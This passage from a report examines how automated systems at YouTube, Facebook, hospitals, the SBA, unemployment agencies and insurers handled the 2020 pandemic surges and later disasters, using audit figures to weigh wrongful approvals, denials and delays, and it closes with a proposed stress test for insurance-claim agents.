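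None of these tests gave agents a limited supply of human reviewers, and only *SRE-Marathon* sustained heavy load for an hour. A better test for an insurer would vary the volume and the type of claim separately. The same agent could handle familiar claims at normal volume, familiar claims at six times that volume, and storm claims at both volumes. The insurer could then see whether errors came from the load, the unfamiliar claims or the combination.

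Such a test would need many more cases than the 13 new kinds of failure in SREGym. The insurer would need about 290 claims in each of the four groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80 to 70 per cent. It would also need to run some claims several times to measure consistency.

The storm claims should include cases with missing documents and cases with conflicting evidence, such as a letter describing a flooded kitchen and a photograph of a dry one. Experts would need to agree in advance on the right response to each case, which might be to ask for more evidence. The test should also shut down a shared tool for hours, because agents can too easily work around random failures of single calls.

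Finally, the agent should be allowed to defer only as many claims as reviewers could handle, which was 2 per cent in the earlier storm example. It should state its confidence before it pays or refuses a claim. The insurer should count wrongful approvals, wrongful denials and delays separately, because an agent that refused every unfamiliar claim would never make a wrongful payment on one.

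## Before-and-after studies: content moderation and hospital alerts in 2020

When COVID-19 arrived in early 2020, video platforms and hospitals already used automated systems daily, though these were not AI agents. YouTube's software scored videos for signs that they broke its rules, and the hospitals' software scored patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The platforms' and hospitals' records make it possible to compare how these systems behaved before and after the pandemic began.

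In the same few weeks, the incoming cases changed, fewer people were free to check them, and some managers changed the settings. A rise in removals or alerts can therefore have more than one cause.

### YouTube's wider net

According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), machine learning normally finds potentially harmful videos and sends them to human reviewers, whose verdicts also help to train the software. Because some offices had fewer staff, automated systems would start to remove some videos without human review, and YouTube warned that some of those videos would break no rules. YouTube's log of pandemic updates (2021) dates this change to 16 March 2020. For videos removed this way, people corrected the software's decisions afterwards instead of approving them first.

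YouTube had considered limiting removals to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. It decided that wrongful removals were the lesser harm. It was strictest about violent extremism and child safety, where it knowingly accepted lower accuracy. Removals in those areas more than tripled, and the removed videos included dares and others that were posted innocently but might endanger children.

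YouTube also made the mistakes less costly. It didn't issue strikes, which are penalties against a channel, for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. It also assigned extra resources to appeals. Tubefilter (2020) gives the number of removals in each quarter, and MyJoyOnline the number of appeals:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
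|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated (approximate) | 41,000 | 163,000 |
| Reinstated per 1,000 removals | 7 | 14 |

Uploaders appealed almost the same share of removals in both quarters, but they won twice as often in the second. The table slightly understates the change, because the new policy was already in force for the last 16 days of the first quarter. The last quarter of 2019 is a cleaner baseline for removals, which Tubefilter (2020) put at 5.9 million. It is less useful for appeals, because YouTube changed how it counted them in June 2020 (YouTube, 2025).

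### Separating the causes at YouTube

The increase in extremism and child-safety removals was at least partly deliberate, since YouTube has said it accepted lower accuracy in those categories. In other categories, the loss of reviewers could have raised removals even if the software's thresholds had stayed the same. In an ordinary quarter, YouTube's reviewers clear millions of videos that the software has flagged. If the software had removed those videos without review, removals would have risen by millions, and the actual rise was 5.3 million. YouTube didn't say how many videos skipped review, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise came from the missing reviewers and how much from the stricter settings.

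The effect of changed inputs is even harder to isolate. Style Magazine's *YouTube is banking on tech to clean up controversial content* reports that YouTube declined to say how much uploads had grown. YouTube also added a page on COVID-19 misinformation to its rules in May, which may have led to more removals. When it announced the reduction in human review, YouTube predicted more mistaken removals, and the share of appeals that succeeded then doubled. The reduction is probably the main reason, though changes in the videos may have contributed.

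It is unclear how much harm the extra removals prevented. YouTube sends a sample of videos to reviewers to estimate what share of all views go to rule-breaking videos, according to its *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*. The share was 0.16 to 0.18 per cent in the last quarter of 2020. BusinessWorld's *YouTube discloses prevalence of rule-breaking videos for first time* reports that it had been steady for six quarters, including the one in which removals nearly doubled. The number of harmful uploads may have risen, and the extra removals may have offset the increase. Or many of the extra videos removed may have been harmless or had few viewers.

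By September, YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that a significant proportion of the extra content removed had not broken any rules, according to an extract in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020). He said human judgement mattered most for hate speech, medical misinformation and harassment, where decisions are more nuanced. YouTube sent returning reviewers to what it called the highest-impact areas.

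The return was gradual. In April 2021, YouTube said it would continue to rely more on technology because infections were rising in some parts of the world. It had removed 9.6 million videos in the first quarter of that year, according to Analysis Group's *YouTube's VVR Methodology*. By the last quarter of 2022, quarterly removals had fallen to 5.6 million (YouTube, 2023), close to the level before the pandemic.

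### Facebook's different choice

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March 2020, but in some categories it accepted fewer removals. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, explains that the company relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide, self-injury and child exploitation. It gave priority to the most harmful of these posts and took action on fewer overall. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* gives figures for the first two quarters, and Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*, for the third:

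| Posts acted on | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Instagram: child nudity and exploitation | 1 million | 479,000 | 1 million |
| Facebook: violent and graphic content | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Facebook: hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

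The drop and recovery on Instagram are consistent with a shortage of reviewers that later eased, although the detection software was also improving. Hate speech removals rose because Facebook had extended its automated detection in several languages, so the company's total would have hidden the decline in the categories that depended most on human reviewers.

Some declines had also begun before the reviewers went home. Facebook acted on 5 million posts about suicide and self-injury in the last quarter of 2019 and on 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, which was mostly over by the time they went home. Their absence is therefore not clearly the cause of the further fall to 911,000.

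Facebook's choice probably left more harmful posts online, but the company couldn't say how many. It normally estimates how often people see some kinds of banned content. In the second quarter it prioritised removing content over measuring it, and produced no estimate for violent and graphic content. Removals in that category fell by 40 per cent, but without the estimate, Facebook could not tell whether users had posted less of it or the company had missed more.

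### Why appeals are a poor measure of error

Facebook also stopped offering appeals in many cases. The Cato Institute, a US think tank, notes that Facebook restored 121,000 posts it had wrongly removed as graphic violence in the first quarter and only 200 in the second. Restorations more likely fell because people had lost the usual way to report a mistake than because the error rate had improved from one in 210 removals to one in 75,500.

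Restorations of posts removed as terrorism moved in the opposite direction. The digital rights group EFF reports that Facebook restored 533,000 such posts in the second quarter without any appeal, about 6 per cent of the 8.7 million it had acted on. In the first quarter, when appeals were available, it had restored 199,200 of 6.3 million, about 3 per cent. The number of restored posts depends on both how many mistakes a company makes and how hard it looks for them.

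YouTube kept appeals open, but its figures still give only a lower limit on wrongful removals. If reviewers decide appeals correctly, then

error rate = share of removals reinstated / share of wrongly removed videos whose owners appeal

YouTube reinstated 0.68 per cent of removed videos in the first quarter of 2020 and 1.43 per cent in the second. The share of removals that were wrong rose from 1.4 to 2.9 per cent if uploaders appealed half of the wrongful removals, and from about 7 to 14 per cent if they appealed a tenth.

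The share of wronged uploaders who appealed may also have changed. An uploader with no strike to remove has less reason to appeal, so YouTube's leniency may have made its mistakes less visible. Published reinstatements doubled as a share of removals, but if the share of wronged uploaders who appealed had dropped from 20 to 10 per cent, the error rate would have quadrupled, from 3.4 to 14.3 per cent. YouTube could have estimated the error rate directly by having people re-examine a random sample of the automatic removals.

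Some owners can't appeal at all. Rudaw describes a YouTube page of footage from Syria that could not be restored because Islamic State had executed its owner, a citizen-journalist, three years earlier. The Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of crimes in the war, counted removals without relying on appeals, by running a script each month to check whether videos it had already copied were still on YouTube. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that the share taken down rose from 13 to 20 per cent in the first part of 2020. The script couldn't show whether each removal was a mistake, and the videos were far from typical of YouTube. But the rise is independent evidence that YouTube removed more of a kind of material that software can easily confuse with extremist propaganda.

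Appeals also miss harmful videos that a platform mistakenly leaves online, because the uploaders have no reason to appeal. YouTube's sampled view rate covers some of these mistakes, but no published sample covered wrongful removals.

### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

Hundreds of US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a risk score from a patient's records and alerts staff when the score is high. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected its scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They used an alert threshold of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day. They then lined up the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case:

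| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35 per cent and the number of alerts rose by 43 per cent. A changed threshold can't explain this, because Wong and colleagues held the threshold constant. A shortage of nurses can't easily explain it either, since the software produced the scores. The remaining explanation is a change in the patients, and the data can be used to roughly separate the effect of patients leaving from that of patients arriving.

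Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many healthier patients. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts spread over 6,634 patients would give a rate of 14 per cent. Cancellations alone could therefore account for at most 5 points of the 11-point rise in the rate. They can't account for any of the 410 additional alerts a day, which must have come from patients with higher scores. The timing also supports this, since between the second and third weeks after the first case the number of patients fell by only 3 per cent but alerts rose by 31 per cent.

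Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so the increase in alerts doesn't show that predictions got worse. Some of the new alerts were probably right. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) found that the virus caused sepsis in 28 per cent of hospital stays with COVID-19 at five Massachusetts hospitals. Even a correct alert could prompt the wrong response, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections.

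The model may also do worse with sicker patients. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions. The study compared hospitals with each other, so it doesn't show how much accuracy changed at any one of them in spring 2020.

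### Michigan switches its alerts off

The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient was admitted. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's researchers, said in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses had reported an increase that felt "untenable". On a ward of 30 patients, the average change across the 24 hospitals would have raised the number of alerts from about three a day to six. The study didn't measure staffing or alert fatigue, so it can't show how much of the nurses' strain came from the alerts rather than their other work.

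YouTube responded to a shortage of reviewers by giving its software more authority, while Michigan switched its software off. The hospital could do this more safely because the alerts only advised staff, who were still looking after the patients. If YouTube had switched off its detection software, it would have lost the source of most of its removals.

Michigan probably lost less by pausing the alerts than a hospital with a better model would have. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that, before the pandemic, only 12 per cent of patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one case. According to the US research institute NHLBI, the model also missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases. It did flag the other third, though, and nobody reported whether any patient came to harm because an alert was missing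 in April 2020.

A higher threshold might have left staff with fewer alerts to answer while still warning them of the most extreme scores. Wong and colleagues didn't report how many alerts would have remained at other thresholds. Hospitals would also have had to check any new threshold on current patients, since a score of 8 might not carry the same risk in a ward full of COVID-19 cases as it had the month before.

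Epic has since updated the model, so the Michigan accuracy figures don't describe the current version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* studied 227,091 hospital stays and still found many false alarms and a heavy alert burden. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a threshold of 25 gave about six false alerts for every true one. If a hospital kept this setting in another pandemic, its staff would already have little attention to spare when alerts suddenly rose.

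## Audits of pandemic loans and unemployment benefits

US agencies that paid out emergency money in 2020 had much more trouble recovering a payment from a fraudster than YouTube had restoring a video it removed by mistake. Government auditors have since spent years examining the agencies' records, and their reports cover both wrongful approvals and wrongful denials. The software in these cases matched applications against databases, applied written rules or scored the risk of fraud, and none of it was an AI agent.

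### An emergency loan from application to payment

The US Small Business Administration (SBA) lends to businesses after disasters. Before the pandemic, it received about 65,000 applications a year, according to its Office of Inspector General's report *Small Business Administration's Initial Disaster Assistance Response to the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2020). By 10 April 2020 it had received more than 4.5 million, including 680,000 in a single day. Most businesses applied for a COVID-19 Economic Injury Disaster Loan (EIDL). By the end of July the SBA had approved 3.2 million of these loans, worth $169 billion, compared with 2.2 million disaster loans of all kinds in the previous 67 years.

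When the SBA looked for a contractor in 2018, it asked for the capacity to process a million applications in 60 days, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Idle on EIDL Fraud* (2022). The contractor's existing system couldn't handle the pandemic surge, so a subcontractor, Rapid Financial Services, hurriedly built a new one.

Suppose a café owner applied that April. The owner filled in an online form stating when the business had opened and how much it earned, but didn't have to send a tax return. In less than a second, Rapid's software compared the owner's identity, email address, phone number and bank account with outside databases. It then recommended approval, refusal or manual review, and attached a flag for each sign of possible fraud. But Rapid estimated that 40 per cent of banks didn't collect enough information about their customers for the software to verify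 an account.

If the software raised a serious flag, the application usually went to a loan officer and then to a team leader, who made the final decision. The SBA expected loan officers to decide four applications an hour and team leaders 10 to 12, a pace that the inspector general said led to "cursory reviews". At that rate, the café owner's file would get about 15 minutes from the loan officer and five or six from the team leader.

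More time might not have helped, because the SBA told loan officers in its guide to approve applications that had failed online identity verification. It also told them to approve applications where the owner's details didn't match, even if a database listed the owner as dead.

Staff couldn't have kept up with the applications even if each person had decided four an hour. The SBA's disaster office had about 3,500 employees and contractors in late March. If all of them had worked at that rate for eight hours a day, the first 4.5 million applications would have taken about 40 working days, while millions more arrived.

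### Approval in batches

Applications without a serious flag did not go to a loan officer. The software grouped them into batches of 25 to 50, and a team leader approved each batch as a whole. The SBA had asked Rapid to add this function. The director of the SBA's processing centre told the subcommittee's staff that team leaders couldn't open the individual files in a batch.

Normally, at least two SBA employees had to approve each loan. An official told the inspector general that the software now counted as the first reviewer and the team leader as the second. But team leaders couldn't open the files, so the software was the only real check.

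The SBA also allowed applications with up to two minor fraud flags into the batches. The flags it considered minor included an email address that failed validation, a phone number with no link to the business, a foreign location, and a business registration that the software couldn't confirm.

*Idle on EIDL Fraud* estimates that as many as 1.6 million of the 3.9 million loans approved through April 2022 had no human review. The SBA curtailed batch approval in August 2020, when it had approved just over 3 million loans, so the unreviewed share in the first few months may have been close to half.

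The staff of the subcommittee's Democratic majority wrote this report, and they blame the Trump administration throughout. Some of their evidence is weak. They note that nearly 95 per cent of EIDL fraud prosecutions involved applications from late March to August 2020, but investigators had had the most time to work on those applications, and there were only 117 prosecutions.

The finding about batches is better supported, because it rests on the contractor's data and SBA documents. The inspector general had already reported in 2020 that team leaders approved batches with "little to no vetting". The 1.6 million figure is a maximum, however. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis accepts that automated checks could have been defensible given the demand, and objects mainly to approving flagged applications without review.

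The SBA approved nearly all the applications it processed in batches but fewer than half of those that the software recommended for manual review. These approval rates don't show how many bad loans human reviewers would have caught in the batches, because the software had sent reviewers the riskier applications.

### Suspicious loans and new tactics

The inspector general searched the loans that the SBA had approved by the end of July 2020 for signs of fraud:

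| Warning sign | Loans | Amount approved |
|---|---|---|
| Same internet address as another approved loan | 977,086 | $62.7 billion |
| Same email address | 319,936 | $26.7 billion |
| Same business address | 260,109 | $15.4 billion |
| Different bank account from the one on the application | 281,414 | $14.3 billion |
| Same bank account as another approved loan | 16,015 | $0.9 billion |

Many loans appear in more than one row, so the amounts can't be added together. The loans in the first row make up 37 per cent of all the money approved.

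The SBA disagreed with the findings, saying that the inspector general had too little evidence of fraud and hadn't ruled out legitimate explanations. For example, an accountant might file applications for several clients from one computer, or an honest applicant might correct a mistyped account number. The inspector general accepted that such cases existed but replied that investigators had already seized more than $450 million from over 15,000 fraudulent loans.

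That sum is less than 1 per cent of the $62.7 billion, though investigators had only just started. The $62.7 billion is best read as the amount that needed investigation, not as an estimate of fraud across the programme.

Fraudsters also adapted to the checks. The inspector general describes a "shower of applications", sent in the hope that at least one would get through. One applicant sent 38, which the software flagged as possible fraud or duplicates. But different loan officers reviewed some of them, and the SBA paid at least two, totalling $384,600. If each application independently had a 5 per cent chance of success, 38 applications would have an 86 per cent chance of producing at least one loan.

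Other applicants exploited the order of the checks by changing their bank account after the software had verified it. In one case, an applicant used a single internet address to apply for 22 loans for farms in six states. After the SBA approved the loans, the applicant redirected the money to accounts at three banks, and the SBA paid out $1.9 million. Rapid closed this gap in mid-August by automatically rechecking the account after every change, which would hardly have delayed an honest applicant.

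Fraudsters adapt to the checks they face, so a check that works in the first week of a surge may fail in the second month, even if nobody has changed the software.

In August the SBA tightened its rules, ordering loan officers to resolve every flag and to decline some flagged applications automatically. It had previously treated a foreign location as minor enough for batch approval, but now this meant automatic refusal. Legitimate businesses declined under these rules had to ask for reconsideration and send more documents.

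*COVID-19 Relief* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes four steps the Small Business Administration (SBA) used to control fraud: automated screening, further data analysis, human review of suspicious files, and referral of likely fraud to the inspector general. The SBA had paid out more than $210 billion of an eventual $385 billion, or about 55 per cent, before all four were in place. It made almost 3 million referrals, but about 2 million had too little information to investigate or had other faults, such as duplicate or incorrect entries.

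### Suspending the random audit of benefits

When the pandemic began, unemployment offices already had a random audit called Benefit Accuracy Measurement. Investigators in each state re-examine representative samples of paid and denied claims. The US Labor Department uses the results to estimate the rate of improper payments, including overpayments and underpayments, and states use them to trace the causes of errors.

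On 18 March 2020 the department told states that they could ask to suspend this audit from 1 April to 30 June, so that its investigators could process claims instead. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2024), an audit by an outside accounting firm, examined six states that did so. Their new claims had tripled in one quarter, from 1.8 million to 5.3 million. The department's standard for regular benefits is that states should make at least 87 per cent of first payments on time, which the auditors measured as within 21 days:

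| State | First payments within 21 days, April to June 2020 |
|---|---|
| Rhode Island | 95% |
| Tennessee | 88% |
| Massachusetts | 86% |
| Arizona | 81% |
| North Carolina | 78% |
| New York | 59% |

Four of the six states missed the standard despite the extra help, and one of them, North Carolina, had also missed it in the previous quarter. The four might have paid even more slowly without the help, so these figures can't show whether the suspension was worthwhile. Across the six states, the share of payments made on time fell further after the suspension ended, from 72 per cent to 51 per cent in the next quarter, probably because offices were still working through the spring backlog.

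The Labor Department defended the suspension as a "logical and common sense" step because the investigators already knew the rules and could start at once, while new employees needed training. Separate teams continued to work on fraud prevention. The department also argued that no level of staffing would have been enough after claims rose by 3,000 per cent.

The auditors replied that they had never accused the department of suspending fraud prevention. They had criticised it for weakening its ability to measure errors without first analysing whether the extra staff would make enough difference. They recommended such an analysis before any future suspension, but the department disagreed.

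A smaller audit might have been a better compromise, since several hundred random checks can estimate the error rate well enough to be useful, no matter how many claims an agency pays. It would still have taken experienced people away from claimants waiting for money, but managers could have learned from it whether their faster decisions were getting worse.

Even a full audit would have missed Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which carried some of the greatest risks, because Benefit Accuracy Measurement sampled only regular claims. Congress had created the programme for self-employed people and others outside the regular system. The Department of Labor had no error rate for it until August 2023, almost two years after it ended.

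The published error rate was 35.9 per cent. Overpayments made up 17 percentage points and underpayments 1.5. The remaining 17.4 points were payments that the department couldn't classify as right or wrong. If all those payments were correct, the error rate was 18.5 per cent. An earlier audit might have left fewer cases unresolved, because claimants and their records are easier to find while a programme is running.

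### Estimating the fraud in unemployment benefits

Government bodies have published very different figures for the losses, partly because they measured different things:

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $5.3 billion | Fraudulent overpayments that states had identified by May 2023 |
| Over $60 billion | GAO's first estimate of fraud |
| $100 billion to $135 billion | GAO's later estimate of fraud |
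| At least $191 billion | The Labor Department inspector general's estimate of all payments that could have been improper, including honest mistakes |

The second figure comes from GAO's February testimony, *Unemployment Insurance* (2023). GAO applied the lower end of the Labor Department's estimated fraud rate for regular benefits to pandemic spending, and warned that this method had limitations. Fraud could easily have been more common in the new programmes, because they had fewer safeguards.

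For its later estimate, published in a September report also titled *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), GAO sampled actual payments, matched them against federal databases and built a statistical model of claims and economic conditions. It also used imputation, which fills in missing information from other data. GAO concluded that 11 to 15 per cent of all the benefits paid between April 2020 and May 2023 had probably gone to fraud.

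The Labor Department disputed the sampling and said that GAO's model "likely overestimates the level of fraud", according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). GAO stood by its estimate. It had used a 95 per cent confidence interval to account for the size and design of the sample, and several data sources and validity checks to account for uncertainty about which payments were fraudulent.

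A confidence interval doesn't account for consistent mistakes in judging which payments were fraudulent, so it can't settle that part of the dispute. GAO said the full extent of the fraud would probably never be known. By May 2023, states had recovered $1.2 billion of fraudulent payments, about 1 per cent of GAO's estimate.

### California loosens its checks

California's Employment Development Department (EDD) received nearly 2.4 million unemployment claims in April 2020, about 13 times as many as a year earlier. The California State Auditor's *Employment Development Department* (2021) reports that EDD, to speed up payments, removed an alert that stopped payment on any claim with a suspected identity problem until the claimant proved who they were. EDD's managers wrongly believed that other safeguards would still stop these payments, and didn't restore the alert until August.

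In the meantime, EDD paid $1 billion on almost 77,000 claims from claimants it never managed to identify, and $490 million on 93,000 claims from claimants who later proved genuine. More than half of the claims that got past the alerts were legitimate, but about two-thirds of the money went to the suspicious ones.

The suspicious claims cost more partly because claimants could claim benefits for earlier weeks. Following federal guidance, EDD automatically backdated claims to the day the claimant reported losing work. One claimant, whose identity EDD never confirmed, filed in August, reported being out of work since early February and received almost $22,000 before EDD blocked further payments.

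In September, EDD began requiring a separate request for backdated money, and claims for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance fell considerably. The new rule may have deterred fraudsters, but the California State Auditor couldn't establish that it caused the fall.

EDD's later checks couldn't make up for the loosened ones. EDD compared claims with employers' records and found 840,000 people who seemed to be working while claiming benefits. Some were committing fraud, and others were victims of identity theft. Staff had to read employers' replies on paper and had completed only 113,000 of these reviews by the end of November.

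One employee handled fraud reports from the public, and that job became vacant in July. Between April and October, EDD responded to fewer than 2 per cent of the reports sent through its website.

### California freezes accounts

In September 2020 Bank of America, which issued the debit cards for benefits, told EDD that it planned to freeze 309,000 suspicious accounts. EDD agreed to 271,000 of these and added 73,000 of its own. The freeze on these 344,000 accounts locked out many genuine claimants, and some told reporters they couldn't pay bills or feed their families.

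Less than two weeks later, EDD asked the bank to unfreeze all 344,000 accounts, again without analysis to support the decision. The bank refused and said EDD had to verify each claimant first. A consultant judged 72,000 of the accounts to be at low risk of fraud, but by 10 December EDD had verified only about 7,500 claimants.

A larger freeze followed within weeks. The Employment Development Department (2021) told the auditor that it had hired a contractor to screen 9.7 million claims for signs of fraud, and that it stopped payment on the 1.4 million the screen marked as high risk. Many people lost access without warning on New Year's Eve, according to ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts*.

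The count of genuine claimants rose slowly:

| Freeze | Claims or accounts | Claimants confirmed as genuine |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 344,000 | About 7,500 by 10 December 2020 |
| December 2020 | 1.4 million, of which 1.1 million had to verify identity | 409,000 by 18 February 2021; more than 600,000 eventually |

*State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*, in Pacific Coast Business Times, gives the February count. *California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022), by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's fiscal adviser, gives the final one. At least 55 per cent of the people who had to verify their identity were therefore genuine, and they waited weeks for their payments.

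Not all of the others had committed fraud. In February, about 454,000 people hadn't opened the email telling them to verify their identity, and another 71,000 had given up or failed. EDD knew or suspected fraud in 67,000 cases. The Legislative Analyst's Office notes that many honest workers had already used up their benefits and had little reason to reply, while others may have given up in frustration. It therefore thinks EDD overestimated fraud in the state's regular programme by counting people who didn't reply as fraudulent.

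If fraud is rare, even a fairly accurate screen can flag more honest claims than fraudulent ones. Suppose 5 per cent of 10 million claims are fraudulent, and a screen correctly classifies 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 90 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag 450,000 fraudulent claims and 950,000 honest ones, so about 68 per cent of the flagged claims would be honest. These rates are invented, and EDD's screen may have been more or less accurate.

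Before it stopped any payments, EDD could have tested its screen by asking a few hundred randomly chosen flagged claimants to prove their identity. If more than half had done so, EDD would have had good reason to give all flagged claimants a deadline to prove their identity before stopping their payments.

EDD also disqualified 3.4 million claims in bulk on the grounds that claimants had failed to send documents by post, at a time when it couldn't process its own mail. About 200,000 people appealed, and the appeals board overturned 78 per cent of those decisions, or roughly 156,000 wrongful denials. People with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal, so the same rate can't be assumed for everyone else.

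Elaine Howle, then State Auditor, told CalMatters (2023) that EDD's behaviour was "almost like a pendulum". EDD let payments through in spring, had little idea by summer how many were wrong, and blocked claims in bulk from September. The SBA similarly moved from batch approvals to automatic refusals.

Better measurement might not have prevented these swings. EDD couldn't show that it had ever replied to the list of almost 66,000 suspicious accounts that Bank of America sent it in July. But without an error rate for the new programme, managers had to rely on banks, complaints and news reports, which tend to reveal one kind of mistake at a time. These encouraged managers to stop payments when the stories were about fraud and to restart them when the stories were about hungry families.

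### The case for speed

The agencies had good reasons to hurry. In the six states that the Labor Department's auditors examined, almost 1.6 million people waited more than 21 days for a first payment. In California, delays affected roughly 5 million workers. Even with loose controls, the SBA took an average of 49 days to fund a loan, a long wait for a closed business that still had to pay rent. If GAO's estimate of fraud is right, at least 85 per cent of unemployment money didn't go to fraudsters, and stricter checks on every claim would have delayed that money too.

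Some missing safeguards would have taken almost no time for each claim, so speed doesn't explain all the losses. By 2016, 35 states were comparing unemployment claims with prison records, but California wasn't. It later estimated that it had paid $810 million on about 45,000 claims in the names of people in prison.

California also automated too little in some parts of the process. Until late July 2020, two employees worked through daily lists that could contain more than 1,000 suspicious claims and stopped the payments by hand. Some claimants collected money before the employees got to their claims. Software that stopped payments immediately would have reduced fraud, but it would also have delayed payments to more honest claimants unless EDD had added staff to verify them.

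### Legal rules and agency decisions

Much of the fraud risk came from the law. The CARES Act, the relief law of March 2020, let the SBA approve a loan based on a credit score and the applicant's own statements about the business. Self-employed people who claimed Pandemic Unemployment Assistance had no employer to confirm that they had lost work. A careful human reviewer following those rules would also have approved many fraudulent applications.

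California's Employment Development Department ran both the regular unemployment programme and the temporary federal one, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which allows a rough comparison. The department attributed about 92 per cent of its $10.4 billion in suspicious payments to the federal programme, but gave the State Auditor no evidence for that share. *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2022) also links the rise in identity theft to the federal programme. If that link is correct, the programme's looser rules probably mattered more than any fault in the department's software.

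The agencies' own decisions added further risks. The SBA stopped asking businesses for tax returns about a week before the CARES Act became law. It also approved loans in batches and told loan officers to pass failed identity checks. EDD removed the payment alerts. In each case, managers either ignored what the software had flagged or turned off its ability to stop payments.

No audit separates the losses caused by the law, the software and these decisions, and it may be impossible to separate them cleanly. For instance, a law that removes the need for a tax return also removes a document that software could have checked.

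### What has changed since

In March 2025, GAO recommended that the SBA and its inspector general agree on what a fraud referral should contain. In February 2026, almost six years after the first pandemic loans, the SBA told GAO that the two had agreed, but GAO was still waiting for evidence that the new process worked.

The agencies now rely on more automated checks. The SBA sometimes used machine learning to pick out files for people to review in its other large pandemic loan scheme, the Paycheck Protection Program. In October 2020, California introduced ID.me, a service that checks documents and biometric data such as a person's face. The state also uses fraud-detection software from Thomson Reuters. These tools verify identities and flag suspicious cases, rather than handling a whole claim as an AI agent might.

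The Employment Development Department (EDD) plans to replace ID.me with another service, Socure, according to its *Fraud Tools Assessment Annual Report*. It will start with 10 per cent of unemployment customers before moving everyone over. If Socure wrongly rejects people, EDD will have a chance to find out while the other 90 per cent are still using ID.me.

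## Insurance claims after disasters: regulators' examinations and insurers' records

Insurers have an advantage over the agencies that paid out pandemic money because claimants are already their customers, so an insurer knows who they are, where they live and what they insured. After a disaster, it still has to work out what happened to each property and how much the policy pays.

### From first report to payment

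A claim usually passes through five steps. An adjuster, the person who handles the claim, may do all of them or share them with software:

| Step | What the insurer has to settle | What software can do after a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| First report | What happened, where and when | Read the form, sort the claim by type and urgency, and send it to a team |
| Coverage check | Whether the policy covers this cause of loss | Compare the claim with the policy and with weather records |
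| Damage estimate | What repair or replacement will cost | Price a list of repairs, or grade damage from images |
| Fraud check | Whether the loss looks false or inflated | Score the claim and refer suspicious ones to investigators |
| Payment | How much to pay, and to whom | Calculate the amount and, for some small claims, send it |

Colin Asselstine, an insurance claims leader at the consultancy Deloitte, told Canadian Underwriter that data checks, coverage checks, routing and status updates are suited to automation in a surge. He would leave complex coverage questions and negotiations to people. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the claims company Crawford & Company expects some simple claims to be processed and approved without an adjuster in 2026. It also reports that few insurers use AI on more than a small scale.

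### How a disaster changes the claims

Several causes may damage one house, and the policy may treat them differently. In a hurricane, wind can open a roof before the sea floods the ground floor, and a standard US home policy covers the wind damage but not the flood damage. After a wildfire, a house that is still standing may contain soot, asbestos or lead, and its owner and the insurer may disagree about whether it needs light cleaning or much more extensive work.

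A total loss makes the damage easier to assess, but the contents are harder to assess because the fire that destroyed the furniture probably destroyed the receipts too. California therefore requires insurers to offer an advance for the contents of a furnished home without asking for an itemised list. The advance is at least 30 per cent of the limit on the building, up to $250,000, so an owner with a $600,000 limit would be offered at least $180,000.

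Repair prices also rise when thousands of owners need builders at once. The California Department of Insurance's *Report of the Targeted Market Conduct Examination of the Claims Practices* (2026) covers State Farm General's response to the January 2025 Los Angeles fires. It describes an estimate that used the labour setting for remodelling instead of new construction. State Farm corrected the setting, but the department still thought the estimate was too low given local demand for labour and materials.

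Organised fraud also becomes harder to recognise. A shared address or near-identical repair estimates might normally expose a group of false claims, but after a fire, honest neighbours may stay in the same hotel and hire the same contractor.

### Project Nemo and small food claims

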